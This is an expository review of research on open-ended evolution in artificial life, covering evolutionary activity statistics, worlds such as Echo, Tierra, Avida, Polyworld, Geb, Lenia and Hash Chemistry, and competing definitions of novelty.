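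The growing strings, in which each extra bit makes a string fitter, miss class 3 whether the components are whole genotypes or positions in the string. Suppose a new bit spreads through the population every ten generations. If the components are whole genotypes, longer ones soon displace each of them, so the strings reach class 2 at best. If the components are positions, every added position lasts for good, so diversity and mean activity both rise without limit. But new activity falls towards zero, because its formula divides a slow, constant supply of new positions by an ever larger diversity. It is reassuring that the definitions exclude the strings, but when the components are positions, they do so only because new activity is an average per component.

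### Echo and the fossil record

Bedau and colleagues applied the test to Echo, an artificial world by the computer scientist John Holland that they considered especially promising. Its agents carry strings of letters, gather resources, and fight, trade or mate depending on how their strings match. An agent reproduces when it has collected enough letters to copy its own string, not according to a fitness assigned from outside.

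The researchers varied the mutation rate, the chance that agents interact and the "tax" of resources that agents give up to stay alive. With almost no mutation, one genotype filled the world, as in the shadow. With mutation near its maximum, nearly every child differed from its parent, so no genotype lasted long enough for selection to favour it. Both extremes gave class 1, as did rare interactions combined with a low tax. Class 2 appeared when the mutation rate was between 0.0001 and 0.1, the chance of interaction between 0.5 and 1, and the tax between 0.15 and 0.4. Diversity levelled off in every run, so Echo never reached class 3.

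For life, they used two databases of when families of organisms first and last appear as fossils, one covering 7,111 families from all kingdoms and the other 3,358 families of marine animals. They chose families because the fossil record of species is too patchy. Nobody can run a shadow of the biosphere, so they counted every family in the record as adaptive, arguing that a badly adapted family would usually die out before leaving a fossil. They put the biosphere in class 3 because, since the Cambrian and despite the mass extinctions, the number of families had risen, new ones had kept appearing, and the mean activity of families had stayed bounded.

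The earlier *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1998) similarly found that total activity rose over time in the fossil record but not in two artificial worlds, one of self-copying programs and the other of Packard's bugs. Bedau, Snyder and Packard suspected that no existing artificial system had reached class 3. They ranked creating such a system "among the very highest priorities" of artificial life and offered the classes as an objective test of success.

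Echo and the fossil record are less directly comparable than their classes suggest. Each Echo run took place at a single site, while the fossils came from a whole planet, and the components were genotypes in Echo but families in the fossil record. The fossil record also has a known bias called the "pull of the present". Fewer old fossils are available to study than recent ones, which makes diversity appear to rise. Bedau and colleagues acknowledged this bias but left estimating its size to later work.

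Geology may have contributed too. Standish, in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, ran the test on Ecolab, a set of equations for species that interact and mutate. Diversity stayed bounded there as well, and a rule due to the ecologist Robert May may explain why. Under this rule, a randomly connected ecosystem is stable only if it has fewer than 1/(*s*<sup>2</sup>*C*) species, where *C* is the share of possible links between species that exist and *s* is the typical link strength. With *s* at 0.5 and *C* at 0.1 the limit is 40 species, and halving *C* doubles it. May's exact rule fails for many ecosystems, but in Ecolab, and apparently in real food webs, systems with more species do have fewer links per pair. A mutation in Ecolab is as likely to add a link as to remove one, so connectivity stays level and diversity can't keep growing.

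Standish then asked what might have lowered connectivity on Earth. Mass extinctions don't seem to explain it, because when a simulated one removed species at random, diversity recovered only to about its old level. The break-up of the supercontinent Pangaea is a better candidate, since species on separate continents can't interact. If the number of species on a landmass grows as its area to the power 0.3, splitting one continent into six equal, isolated pieces multiplies the total by 6<sup>0.7</sup>, or about 3.5. By this calculation, which Standish called rough, the break-up would account for a significant part of the growth in diversity since the Permian. To that extent, the fossil record would fall in class 3 because the continents moved, rather than because of any difference in how life evolves.

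### Four toy worlds

A year after the call for a class 3 system, Maley tried to build one in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, using the simplest models possible. Each model is a grid of 256 by 256 niches, and each species has a 32-bit genotype. Each run starts with a single species or host–parasite pair and stops before the grid fills up.

- In the first model, species spread into empty neighbouring niches and every new species differs from its parent by one bit. Diversity climbs, but nothing selects among the species, so the model behaves exactly like its shadow.
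- The second model lets neighbours compete, and the species most unlike its rivals wins. Diversity and mean activity rise, but new activity appears to drift towards zero.
- The third places parasites on hosts that never change. A parasite does better the more of its bits match its host's. Diversity, mean activity and new activity all rise, although new activity was still below the shadow's when the runs ended.
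- In the fourth, hosts evolve as well and do better the less they match. Diversity rises and new activity stays above the shadow's, while mean activity levels off.

Maley concluded that the third and fourth models had achieved unbounded evolutionary activity, though for the third he assumed that its new activity would eventually overtake the shadow's. He also thought that nobody would be satisfied with the third as an example of open-ended evolution, because its niches come from the programmer and its products never surprise anyone. He therefore proposed two more requirements: that organisms create niches for one another, and that the most complex organisms become more complex without limit.

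Channon, in *Passing the ALife test*, rejected both claims of success. The third model produced less new activity than its shadow, and Channon saw no reason to expect that to change. The fourth had a lower mean activity than its shadow. Maley had also stopped both models while they were still filling their grids. Channon is right if the test is applied strictly, but Maley had an answer to each of the last two objections.

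Mean activity was low in the fourth model because its species were in an arms race. When a successful mutation spreads among the parasites, it favours hosts that can resist it and so becomes useless. Adaptations in this model therefore disappear sooner than they would by chance. A measure based on age will miss this kind of evolution, however fast it is. Maley suggested looking instead for components that are both young and unusually numerous.

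Every finite world fills up eventually, so a test can find unbounded growth only if it stops before then. Maley argued that life on Earth is still growing into its available space, since most of the sunlight that reaches the planet goes unused. If so, the class 3 result for fossils also describes a growth phase, and it's hard to see why stopping early should disqualify a grid but not a planet. The toy models lack anything interesting to grow into, but the statistics don't measure that.

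### Normalising each component

Channon found two faults in the original test while applying it to Geb, his own artificial world. One is that it relies on mean activity, which a single indispensable gene can make unbounded. If a world has ten components, and one lasts for ever while new ones replace the other nine every 100 steps, the mean activity after a million steps is above 100,000. Channon proposed using the median to judge whether activity is accumulating. In this example it stays below 100, because nine of the ten components are always less than 100 steps old.

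The choice matters because Channon widened class 3. Bedau and colleagues had noted that total activity could also grow without limit if mean activity per component did, but they had never seen this happen. Channon split the class into 3a (unbounded diversity), 3b (unbounded mean activity) and 3c (both).

The other fault is that the shadow population starts as a copy of the real one but then diverges from it. After millions of steps of random selection, its creatures have little in common with the evolved ones, and mutations no longer have the same range of likely effects in the two populations. Comparing them therefore no longer shows what random selection would have done to the creatures that actually evolved.

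Channon, in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, dealt with this by resetting the shadow. At regular intervals the program takes a snapshot of the real population, makes the shadow an exact copy of it, and lets the shadow run under random selection until the next snapshot. It then scores each component separately:

Δ<sup>N</sup> = Δ<sup>R</sup> − Δ<sup>S</sup>

Δ<sup>R</sup> is 1 if the component exists in the real run at that snapshot and 0 if it doesn't, and Δ<sup>S</sup> is the same for the shadow. The component gains a point when it is present in the real run but missing from the shadow, where selection is random, and loses a point in the opposite case. Its normalised activity is the running total of these points. A gene present at five snapshots in the real run, but missing from the shadow at three of them, scores 3 instead of the 5 it would get from the old counter.

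This gives a neater way to decide when selection has favored a component. A gene with no effect on survival is as likely to score below zero as above it. The most negative score in a run therefore shows roughly how far chance alone can move a score from zero, and any score further above zero than that is probably due to selection. In Channon's runs the lowest score was typically about −10 and always above −30, so he set the threshold at 30. Each component is counted as new only once, when its score first passes the threshold.

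The result depends on the interval between resets. If it is too short, even a vital gene that many creatures carry does not have time to disappear from the shadow under random selection, so the gene receives no credit. Channon used an interval of 1,000 time steps and found that the most successful components often disappeared from the shadow within it.

Stout and Spector (2005) looked for a system that reached class 3 in the improved test but was plainly unlike life. They tried populations drifting at random, populations evolving under a fixed fitness function, and populations whose fitness function changed at regular intervals. None reached class 3. They observed that if a simple fitness function stays the same, innovation stops, and if it changes, old adaptations lose their value and their activity disappears. Channon reports in *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*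 that Stout and Spector considered normalising each component particularly important to the test's success.

Their failure is good evidence that the test rejects simple evolutionary algorithms, but it doesn't rule out every trivial way of passing. Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues pointed out in *The MODES Toolbox* that the median can mislead too. In a world with eleven genes, for example, six might be essential and never change, while new versions of the other five appear every so often, each lasting long enough to count as adaptive before it is replaced. The median gene is one of the permanent six, so its activity grows forever, and the replacements keep new activity positive. The test therefore puts this world in class 3b, even though the part that evolves never accumulates anything.

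### What fixed components hide

Every version of the test has a further weakness, which Bedau, Snyder and Packard acknowledged in 1998 as the "emergence problem". The researcher must decide what the components are before counting them. If evolution then produces a new kind of thing, such as a body made of many cells, the test does not count it. The computer scientist David Ackley has likewise objected that choosing components in advance hides major transitions, which are among the most important events an open-ended process could produce. Fossil data avoid this problem only because biologists identified the families after they had evolved.

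Bedau and colleagues replied that a big change at one level should leave traces at others. Counters for cell types would have shown a burst of activity when multicellular life arose, and the Echo data contained no such burst. This is a fair argument that no such change happened in Echo, but it would be less useful in a more active system, where a burst of new cell types could occur with or without a major transition.

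Choosing components is difficult even when no transition is expected. In Geb, many mutations make no difference to the creature, so counting whole genotypes would treat identical creatures as different. Channon counted only the parts of the genetic rules that creatures used as they developed and that mutation could rarely alter without harm. The choice was sensible, but it required detailed knowledge of how Geb works. The same world might also be classified differently depending on whether genes or genotypes are counted.

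Diversity can't be unbounded in a finite computer or on a finite planet, so Channon now treats a claim of unbounded diversity as shorthand for a claim of indefinite scalability. This is Ackley's term, and here it means that the maximum diversity a system can reach keeps rising as its physical limits are raised. Testing the claim requires a series of runs with increasing memory or population size. If the claim is right, diversity should reach a higher level with each increase.

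Researchers still use the activity statistics, partly because the first step, measuring total activity, requires only a record of which components existed when. If total activity levels off, they don't need to build a shadow. De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, counted genes in a program called the Tree of Life Simulation and found that its total activity could grow without bound.

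### Measuring the hallmarks separately

Dolson and colleagues thought that trying to label systems as open-ended or not had been largely unproductive. They preferred to treat open-endedness as a matter of degree and measure several of its signs separately, so that researchers could change one feature of a world and see which signs improved. Their MODES toolbox, published in 2019, has four measures.

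All four need a way to ignore mutants that are about to die out. MODES normally uses a persistence filter in place of a shadow. The program marks every organism alive at some moment, waits a fixed number of generations, and keeps only the marked organisms that still have living descendants. Where possible, it also reduces each genome to its informative sites. It disables one site at a time and counts the site as informative if fitness falls. The measures apply to whatever remains:

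- Change is the number of components that pass the filter now but did not at the previous time point.
- Novelty is the number that have never passed it before.
- Complexity is the largest number of informative sites in any one component.
- Ecology is the Shannon entropy of the population, −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*, where *p* is each component's share of those that passed. It rises with the number of components and with how evenly they are represented.

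Suppose components A and B passed the filter last time, B, C and D pass it now, and C had passed long ago. Change is 2, because C and D did not pass last time, but novelty is 1, because only D had never passed before. If the three current components are equally common, ecology is log<sub>2</sub> 3, or 1.58 bits. If B makes up 90 per cent and the others 5 per cent each, ecology falls to 0.57 bits.

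Measuring change and novelty separately can reveal populations that keep returning to earlier genotypes. Dolson and colleagues tested the toolbox on strings of 20 bits, in which each bit's contribution to fitness depended on three others. Ordinary populations soon showed almost no change or novelty. When strings lost fitness for resembling one another, change rose and stayed high but novelty didn't, apparently because the population was returning to earlier genotypes. This was also the only treatment that clearly raised the ecology measure. Complexity reached its maximum of 20, the length of the string.

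Complexity has no counterpart in the activity statistics, but it was informative in Avida, a world of self-copying programs. When the programs had no task except copying themselves, complexity rose quickly, then fell and levelled off, since shorter code copies faster. When they could earn extra processor time by performing logical operations, complexity was still rising at the end of the runs. Novelty slowly declined in Avida, presumably because useful mutations became harder to find.

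Dolson and colleagues admit that the measure is crude. If a genome carries two copies of a vital gene, disabling either one alone does no harm, so neither copy counts as informative. A robust genome can therefore look simpler than a fragile one that does the same job.

Channon's main objection is to the persistence filter. A lineage can survive for many generations by luck, and the shadow was meant to subtract the effect of luck. The toolbox's own results support his objection. In the bit-string experiments, novelty continued to the end only when the mutation rate was high, and Dolson and colleagues explain that drift was preserving new lineages for long enough to pass the filter. A longer wait removes more of these lineages. Without selection, a population of *N* individuals typically needs about 2*N* generations before all its members descend from one of those alive at the start, but the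 bit-string experiments waited only *N*. Selection shortens the time needed, and Dolson and colleagues see some value in including drift because it can matter to evolution. Anyone who wants to measure adaptation alone can still use MODES with a shadow.

Dolson and colleagues also recommend testing whether a trend is bounded by fitting several curves to the data and checking whether the best one has an upper limit, as Lenski's team did with bacterial fitness. This is more reliable than judging by eye whether a line on a graph is levelling off, as earlier researchers seem to have done. The toolbox doesn't yet measure major transitions, and Dolson and colleagues invited other researchers to add a way to do so.

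## How far have artificial worlds got?

Alastair Channon's Geb is the only self-contained artificial world known to have passed the stricter form of the activity test. The more famous worlds, Tierra, Avida and Polyworld, each produced something remarkable and then levelled off. Geb's record is hard to interpret because nobody can tell what its creatures are doing after the early stages of a run.

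### Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, the world of self-copying programs, at the University of Delaware around 1990. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* treats processor time as the programs' energy and memory as their material. The memory had room for 60,000 instructions, according to Messenger's *Digital Darwinism* (1992), an article in the university's magazine. Ray started each run with a single hand-written program that did nothing but copy itself. Random bit flips in the memory produced mutants. Once the memory was full, a routine called the reaper killed old or defective programs to make room for new ones.

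Parasites soon appeared, which were shorter programs that had lost their copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. They copied faster than their hosts but couldn't replace them, because they needed hosts to reproduce. Hosts then evolved immunity, and some became hyper-parasites, which captured the processor time of any parasite that tried to use them. Later programs could copy themselves only in groups, and then cheats exploiting the groups evolved. Ray (1995) emphasises that all this came from one rudimentary ancestor and that nobody programmed the interactions.

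Runs then settled into variations on these ways of life. One likely reason is that Tierra offers few others. A program can copy itself more efficiently, use another program's code or avoid being used, and the early creatures had already done all three. Tierra is good evidence that an ecology can arise unplanned, but weaker evidence that evolution can build complexity in a computer, because a parasite is mostly a host with a part missing. Taylor and colleagues report that Channon, at the York workshop, asked for complex behaviour that is more than a few mutations away from a hand-written ancestor.

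### Avida and the equals function

In Avida, programs also copy themselves and mutate, but they can earn extra processor time by performing logic operations. Richard Lenski, who runs the long-term bacterial experiment, used Avida with computer scientists and a philosopher to study a problem that had worried Darwin. An organ such as the eye needs many parts working together, so it can't have appeared all at once. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (*Nature*, 2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues asked whether mutation and selection could build a function that depends on many parts from nothing.

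Their target was EQU ("equals"), a function that compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logical instruction available was nand, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise 1. EQU takes at least five nands, more than any of the eight simpler functions that also earned a reward. Performing a function that needed *n* nands multiplied a program's speed by 2<sup>*n*</sup>, so the easiest doubled it and EQU multiplied it by 32. The shortest EQU program the team could write by hand had 19 instructions.

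Every population began as 3,600 copies of an ancestor with 50 instructions. Fifteen of these did the copying and the other 35 did nothing. The researchers then varied which functions earned a reward.

| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All but one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they tested more genotypes on average than the populations rewarded for every function, 21.5 million against 12.2 million. They failed because selection did not favour keeping the simpler functions from which EQU could be built. No particular simpler function was essential, however, and the 23 successful populations reached EQU by different routes, after 51 to 721 mutational steps.

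Lenski and colleagues traced one of these routes in full. EQU appeared at step 111, in a program of 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them removed the function. The mutation just before that step knocked out a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half, and only two programs ever carried the resulting genotype. Yet when the researchers reversed this mutation in the first program that could perform EQU, the program lost the ability, so a search that discarded every harmful mutation would have missed this route.

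Lenski and colleagues rewarded useful intermediate steps, and some readers might object that this made the result too easy to achieve. They replied that Darwin's theory requires such steps, which is a good answer to the question they were asking. But people wrote the list of rewards, and that is a problem for open-ended evolution. In the population the team traced, programs performed all nine functions from step 306 onwards. The lineage went on mutating until step 344 but had no further function to gain. The experiment explains how evolution can reach a distant goal, but not how an artificial world could keep supplying new ones.

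### Polyworld and brains that are good enough

Larry Yaeger designed Polyworld to explore whether open-ended evolution could produce artificial intelligence. Its agents move around a plane with food and walls, and the wiring of their brains evolves. Each agent sees the world from its own position as a row of pixels. Its neural network controls seven behaviours, including moving, eating, attacking and mating. Agents use energy for every action and regain it by eating food or one another. Two agents reproduce when they meet and both try to mate, so there is no fitness function.

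Yaeger (2009), in *How evolution guides complexity*, tested whether natural selection makes these brains more complex. The measure was

*C* = *H*(*X*) − Σ *H*(*x<sub>i</sub>* | the rest),

where *H*(*X*) is the entropy of the whole network, or how unpredictable its activity is, and each term in the sum is the unpredictability left in one neuron once the activity of all the others is known. Take three neurons that are each on half the time. If they fire independently, *C* is 3 − 3 = 0 bits. If they always fire together, it is 1 − 0 = 1. If two are independent and the third fires only when exactly one of them does, it is 2 − 0 = 2. The measure therefore favours networks whose parts do different things but still depend on one another.

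Yaeger ran ten simulations of about 400 generations, each paired with a control much like a neutral shadow. At first, complexity rose faster under selection, because the founding agents could not keep their numbers up. By about step 4,000 of 30,000, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The agents had learned to stay near the two patches of food and to eat and mate often, and in most runs this was good enough. Selection then mainly preserved what they had, although complexity later jumped in a few runs. In the controls, complexity kept drifting upwards, and its average overtook that of the selected runs at about step 7,000.

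In another experiment Yaeger made complexity the fitness function. Complexity reached about 0.9, roughly three times the level in the other runs, but the agents didn't look for food. For a time most of them turned in tight circles, which gave their brains plenty of varied but related input. Their behaviour is a reason to doubt that rising complexity alone is a sign of open-ended evolution. Under natural selection, complexity rose only while it helped agents to live in a simple world.

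### How Geb works

Geb has no food, energy or list of rewards. Its standard world is a 20-by-20 grid that wraps around at the edges, with room for one agent per square. An agent can turn left or right, move forward, or either kill or reproduce with the agent in front of it. The child goes into the square beyond the mate or, if that is occupied, replaces the mate. An agent's survival therefore depends almost entirely on what other agents do. Channon calls this biotic selection, and it means that every new behaviour changes the conditions under which all the others evolve.

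Each agent has a neural network whose neurons carry binary labels. For example, an output neuron whose label begins with 01 triggers reproduction, and one whose label begins with 100 triggers an attack. Input neurons receive signals from matching output neurons in nearby agents, and the signals are stronger when the agents are closer. Agents therefore sense only the activity of one another's neural networks. Some output neurons trigger no action, but neighbours can still detect them, so signals can evolve.

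Every agent is born with three neurons, and its genome encodes rules for growing more instead of describing the network directly. A rule applies to neurons whose labels begin in a certain way, and it can relabel a neuron, delete it or add a second one with new connections. If several rules fit, the most specific applies. Evolution can therefore refine a successful rule by adding a narrower one and keeping the old rule as a fallback. Genomes start as a single bit and can grow because recombination always cuts the two parents' genomes one position apart.

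In every run Channon examined, the first species to dominate consisted of agents that turned in circles while trying to kill and mate at the same time. They reacted to one another's signals, which kept groups of them turning. They killed so many agents that there was always empty space, where rivals appeared. These rivals, which Channon called rebels, used the circling agents' signals to turn towards them, then held their direction and attacked. The numbers of agents killing and reproducing kept shifting after that, which suggests further species evolved, but the agents' networks were too tangled for Channon to work out what they were doing.

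### What does passing the test show?

Channon applied the activity statistics to the genes that agents used to grow their brains. One early run lasted six million time steps and included more than 580 million births. Useful genes stayed in the population while new ones kept joining them, so activity accumulated and new activity remained positive. This put Geb in the unbounded class under the original test. But Channon preferred to measure the activity of the median gene, and its surplus over the shadow at first appeared to be bounded. In the stricter test, median activity rose with no sign of a limit.

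These results came from a typical run. Of the twenty runs in the second set, three effectively died out and two stagnated when the only surviving species stopped reproducing. Channon blamed the tiny population, and some evidence supports him. When a population in the first set stagnated in the same way, a few agents introduced from any of the other runs quickly displaced it.

Channon designed both Geb and the stricter test, which is a reason for caution, although Stout and Spector tried to fool the test and failed. A more specific worry is that the number of different genes in use in Geb was bounded, so its activity grew only because genes lasted longer and longer. A world with a permanent core of genes could pass in the same way by replacing a few others from time to time. To rule that out, someone would have to show that Geb's creatures can keep adding to what they have.

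Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and Lisa Soros objected more bluntly in their 2017 essay for O'Reilly that, whatever the test results, anyone watching could see that all such worlds were "still a far cry from nature". Creatures learned to chase each other or grow faster, but little else of interest was obvious. They suggested that the activity statistics may come to be seen as the Turing test of open-endedness, an inspiring first attempt but not the final word.

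Channon concedes much of this. Because a measurement can be wrong, he advises researchers to look at what has evolved as well, which either supports the measurement or exposes a flaw in it. Geb can't be checked this way for long, so Channon wants a world that passes the same test while showing a long sequence of increasingly complex behaviours that people can see. Evolving bodies together with brains might achieve this. In 1994 the computer artist Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures with jointed bodies, and anyone could see how they moved and competed, although he bred them with a fitness function.

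The objection is stronger than this reply suggests if it means that Geb's later behaviour is dull, and weaker if it means only that the behaviour is hard to see. Geb is too opaque for anyone to tell which is true. But Channon has also measured how complex Geb's agents can become, and the result supports Stanley and his co-authors.

### Does a bigger world help?

David Ackley regards major transitions as the most important part of open-ended evolution. Each transition makes individuals larger and slower, so fewer of them fit in a given space. Taylor and colleagues report his conclusion that a finite world must eventually contain only one individual, which lives for ever. By this argument, no finite system can be open-ended, and the useful question is what happens when the system grows.

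Ackley calls a design indefinitely scalable if it supports open-ended growth in computing without substantial re-engineering. In an evolving world that scales this way, every limit on diversity or complexity should rise when the world gets more memory, space or population. No experiment can show that this would continue forever, so Channon recommends reporting how far the limits have been raised to date. Ackley also concludes that researchers should give up worlds where every part updates in step by fixed rules, because a machine that keeps growing can't keep all its parts synchronised or free of faults.

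Channon carried out the experiment in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (2019). He varied two limits, the length of the world's sides (from 10 to 80 squares) and the maximum number of neurons in a brain (from 20 to 160), and did twenty runs for each of the sixteen combinations. Some runs took years and included billions of births. He measured complexity as the largest number of different genes active in the growth of any one agent's brain.

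Complexity kept increasing when the limits on neurons and population rose together, but approached a ceiling when only one rose. The increase therefore can't be explained merely by larger brains having room for more useless genes, or merely by a larger population having a better chance of finding an unusual agent, because raising the corresponding limit alone would then have been enough. This partly answers the worry about a permanent core of genes, since agents do acquire more when they have room for them.

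The increase was very slow. For worlds with sides of 10*s* squares and a limit of 20*s* neurons, the best fit was

complexity = 10.17 + 1.87 log<sub>2</sub> *s*.

Each doubling of *s* quadruples the possible population and doubles the possible brain size, but adds fewer than two active genes to the most complex agent. In the largest world tested, with *s* = 8, that agent has about 16. Channon extrapolated this trend to *s* = 8 million, which would allow 6.4 quadrillion agents with up to 160 million neurons each. The most complex agent would still have only about 53 active genes, compared with around 20,000 protein-coding genes in worms, mice and humans.

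Extending a line a millionfold beyond the data proves little about what would happen, and a gene in Geb is not equivalent to a gene in a mouse. Channon also notes that life has had far larger populations, about 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> bacteria and similar cells, so the slow growth doesn't necessarily conflict with biology. The formula doesn't support this, because it gives only about 100 genes for a world with that many agents and a neuron limit raised along with the population. The simplest free-living bacteria have more. Either life's complexity grows faster with its resources than Geb's does, or the two gene counts can't be compared.

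*Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) cites the Geb result as evidence that a shortage of computing power at least partly holds artificial life back. Single processors have stopped getting much faster, so future worlds will have to run on many processors at once. More hardware would help Geb, but complexity there grows only logarithmically, so the gains would soon become small. Channon therefore says the grand challenge for this kind of open-ended evolution is to make complexity grow faster in a world that is already indefinitely scalable. He thinks the most promising approach is a world that generates its own major transitions or becomes better at evolving over time, but how to build one is an open question.

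### Lenia and its successors

Other researchers write rules closer to physics and let creatures form as patterns, instead of defining them as objects. The best-known example is Bert Chan's Lenia, a smooth version of John Conway's Game of Life. In Conway's game, cells on a grid switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. In Lenia, each cell holds a number between 0 and 1. At every step, the program takes a weighted average of the cells around each cell, and a growth function turns that average into a small increase or decrease in the cell's number. With suitable settings, this produces soft-edged patterns that look like microbes and glide, spin or pulse.

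Patterns in the original Lenia don't evolve by themselves. One set of rules governs the whole grid, so a pattern has no rules of its own to pass on, and people or search programs find new patterns by changing the rules. In Flow-Lenia, a later variant, the total amount of matter stays the same, so a pattern can grow only by gathering matter from elsewhere. The matter also carries its own rule settings as it moves, so patterns with different rules can meet and compete in one world.

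*Towards Large-Scale Simulations of Open-Ended Evolution in Continuous Cellular Automata* (2023) describes an attempt to let Lenia's patterns evolve on a large scale, with genetic information stored locally and no fitness function. Patterns copied themselves, and those that spread survived. The runs produced diverse and novel patterns at first, but fast-expanding ones then tended to take over, as had happened in Tierra. The proposed remedies include conserving mass and making patterns use energy, so that they can't expand freely. Ackley would rule out a world like Lenia because all its cells update together by a fixed rule.

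### Hash Chemistry

Hiroki Sayama's Hash Chemistry is an attempt to find the simplest model in which evolution never runs out of possibilities. If selection acts only on single particles, a world with 1,000 types of particle has 1,000 possible entities. If selection also acts on groups, pairs add 500,500 more and groups of three add about 167 million. Sayama calls this expansion a cardinality leap. The model scores groups of any size with a standard hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for that input. A slight change to a group gives it an unrelated score. However good the current winner is, a larger group may still score higher.

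It took several versions to get this idea to work. *Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, July 2026) reviewed and extended them. In the original, particles moved in a two-dimensional space and became so crowded that the program ran very slowly, and groups could grow only to a limited size. A version without space was fast and produced ever larger groups, but had little diversity. A third, on a grid, showed no meaningful adaptation.

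The current version also uses a grid, and its individuals are patches of touching, occupied cells. The program picks two occupied cells at random, finds the patches they belong to and scores both. The patch with the higher score copies itself over the other's location, and the copied cells occasionally die or mutate. Average scores rise at first and then fall as patches crowd and damage one another, so success comes to depend on more than the score.

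Horiguchi and Sayama first tested the effects of letting patches compete only with others nearby, and of having the hash function sometimes score the two rivals as a pair, which allows circular relations, as in rock, paper, scissors. They counted how many of 30 runs produced a growing population, how many cells each act of copying involved near the end, and how many different patterns had ever copied themselves. Local competition led to larger patterns. Scoring rivals as a pair about 40 per cent of the time gave the greatest variety, but doing so every time kept patterns small, because no pattern had a lasting advantage.

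The second set of experiments varied the size of the world, again with competition across the whole grid. On grids with sides of up to 300 cells, patches stayed at two or three cells on average, but the number of different patterns kept rising throughout the 20,000 steps. Horiguchi and Sayama conclude that novelty can continue after complexity has levelled off. This novelty is modest, like that of the growing strings, because 1,000 cell types allow so many three-cell patterns that the count can rise for a very long time without any pattern doing something new.

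On grids with sides of 320 cells or more, at least half the runs ended differently, with one patch growing to tens of thousands of cells and taking over nearly all the copying. This happened because of the way the program picks contestants. A patch that holds a share *p* of the occupied cells enters a contest with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>, or about 2*p* when *p* is small, so bigger patches get more chances to copy themselves and grow further. On small grids, the edges stopped a growing patch before it could get far. When the researchers removed the boundary by joining opposite edges, a giant patch appeared in 29 of 30 runs, even on small grids, and filled about 65 per cent of the space whatever the grid's size.

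Some participants at York had suspected that existing worlds might need only more time and space. In Hash Chemistry, more space replaced many competing patterns with one very large one. That pattern's size keeps rising with the size of the world. Measured by size, complexity would therefore be indefinitely scalable and grow much faster than in Geb, but Horiguchi and Sayama don't claim this because they regard size as only a simple proxy for complexity. They also don't consider the hash function essential, and suggest that a language model might evaluate the patterns instead.

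## What counts as open-ended, and does it depend on the observer?

Hash Chemistry keeps producing patterns that have never copied themselves before, but on its smaller grids they average only two or three cells. Whether that makes it open-ended depends on the definition. Some definitions list kinds of novelty to look for, and others are mathematical conditions. Anyone applying a definition must first make a choice, such as what counts as a new kind of thing, and researchers disagree about how objective that choice can be.

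### Kinds of novelty

At the York workshop in 2015, participants drew up a list of hallmarks, meaning signs of open-ended evolution that an observer could look for. Taylor and colleagues put them in two groups:

- ongoing adaptive novelty, which includes new adaptations, new kinds of entity, major transitions, and changes in the ability to evolve (evolvability);
- ongoing growth of complexity, either in the most complex entities or in the interactions between entities, as when a food web becomes more intricate.

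A single new adaptation or major transition isn't enough, because the process has to continue. The entries also overlap. A new kind of entity may be new because of a new adaptation, and may also be more complex. After a workshop in Tokyo in 2018, Packard and colleagues therefore replaced the list with four kinds of ongoing generation: interesting new entities and interactions, evolvability, major transitions, and semantic evolution. Semantic evolution is change in what things mean within a system. Their example is a web service whose users kept changing the meaning of tags by combining them in new ways. They offered the categories as provisional and could not agree on the best way to classify open-ended evolution.

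The Tokyo list also includes the word "interesting" in its definition. Packard and colleagues admit that the word is vague and subjective, but they needed something to exclude systems such as Hintze's grid, whose endless new paths are all statistically alike.

*Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) defines novelty relative to a model, which is a description of the system, and a meta-model, which is the set of concepts used to build that description. Variation is a change that the model can already describe, such as a larger beak on a finch. Innovation, such as a new species in an ecosystem, requires a change to the model but no new concepts. Emergence requires a new concept, as the first many-celled organism would for someone whose concepts covered only single cells. A system is open-ended if it can continually produce innovation or emergence,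 not just variation.

Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, kept the three categories but called them exploratory, expansive and transformational novelty. Banzhaf and colleagues compare each novelty with the current model, so they count the first major transition as emergence but later ones only as innovations. Taylor compares every novelty with the model the observer started with, so later transitions still count as transformational. He also accepts exploratory novelty as a form of open-endedness if it is adaptive and ongoing, because a fixed space of possibilities may be too large to explore within the lifetime of the universe.

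Taylor illustrates the categories with simulated creatures that at first can only slither like snakes. Limbs of a new length would be exploratory, walking on legs would be expansive because it is another way of moving forward over land, and flight would be transformational. If one sort of change keeps happening in such a world, whether the world counts as open-ended depends on which of the four schemes is used.

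| What keeps appearing | York | Tokyo | Banzhaf and colleagues | Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful new limb lengths | Yes, as new adaptations | Only if interesting | No, this is variation | Yes, exploratory |
| New ways to move over land | Yes | Only if interesting | Yes, innovation | Yes, expansive |
| New ways to fly, after the first | Yes | Only if interesting | Yes, but only innovation | Yes, transformational |

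The answer can also depend on who writes the model. If a model describes strings of exactly 20 bits, each bit added to the growing strings requires a new model and so counts as innovation. If the model describes strings of any length, the same bits count only as variation. Banzhaf and colleagues accept that their categories are relative in this way. Their scheme still depends on a judgement about what is "interesting", but people who use it must state that judgement explicitly, so others can dispute it.

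### Why the York workshop chose pluralism

Taylor and colleagues concluded that there is more than one important kind of open-ended evolution, so there is no single correct definition. They asked researchers to say which kind they mean and, wherever possible, to define it in a way that others can measure. They also wanted to separate the hallmarks of open-ended evolution from the mechanisms that might explain it. As Channon pointed out at the workshop, if rising complexity were part of the definition, nobody could ask whether open-ended evolution causes complexity to rise.

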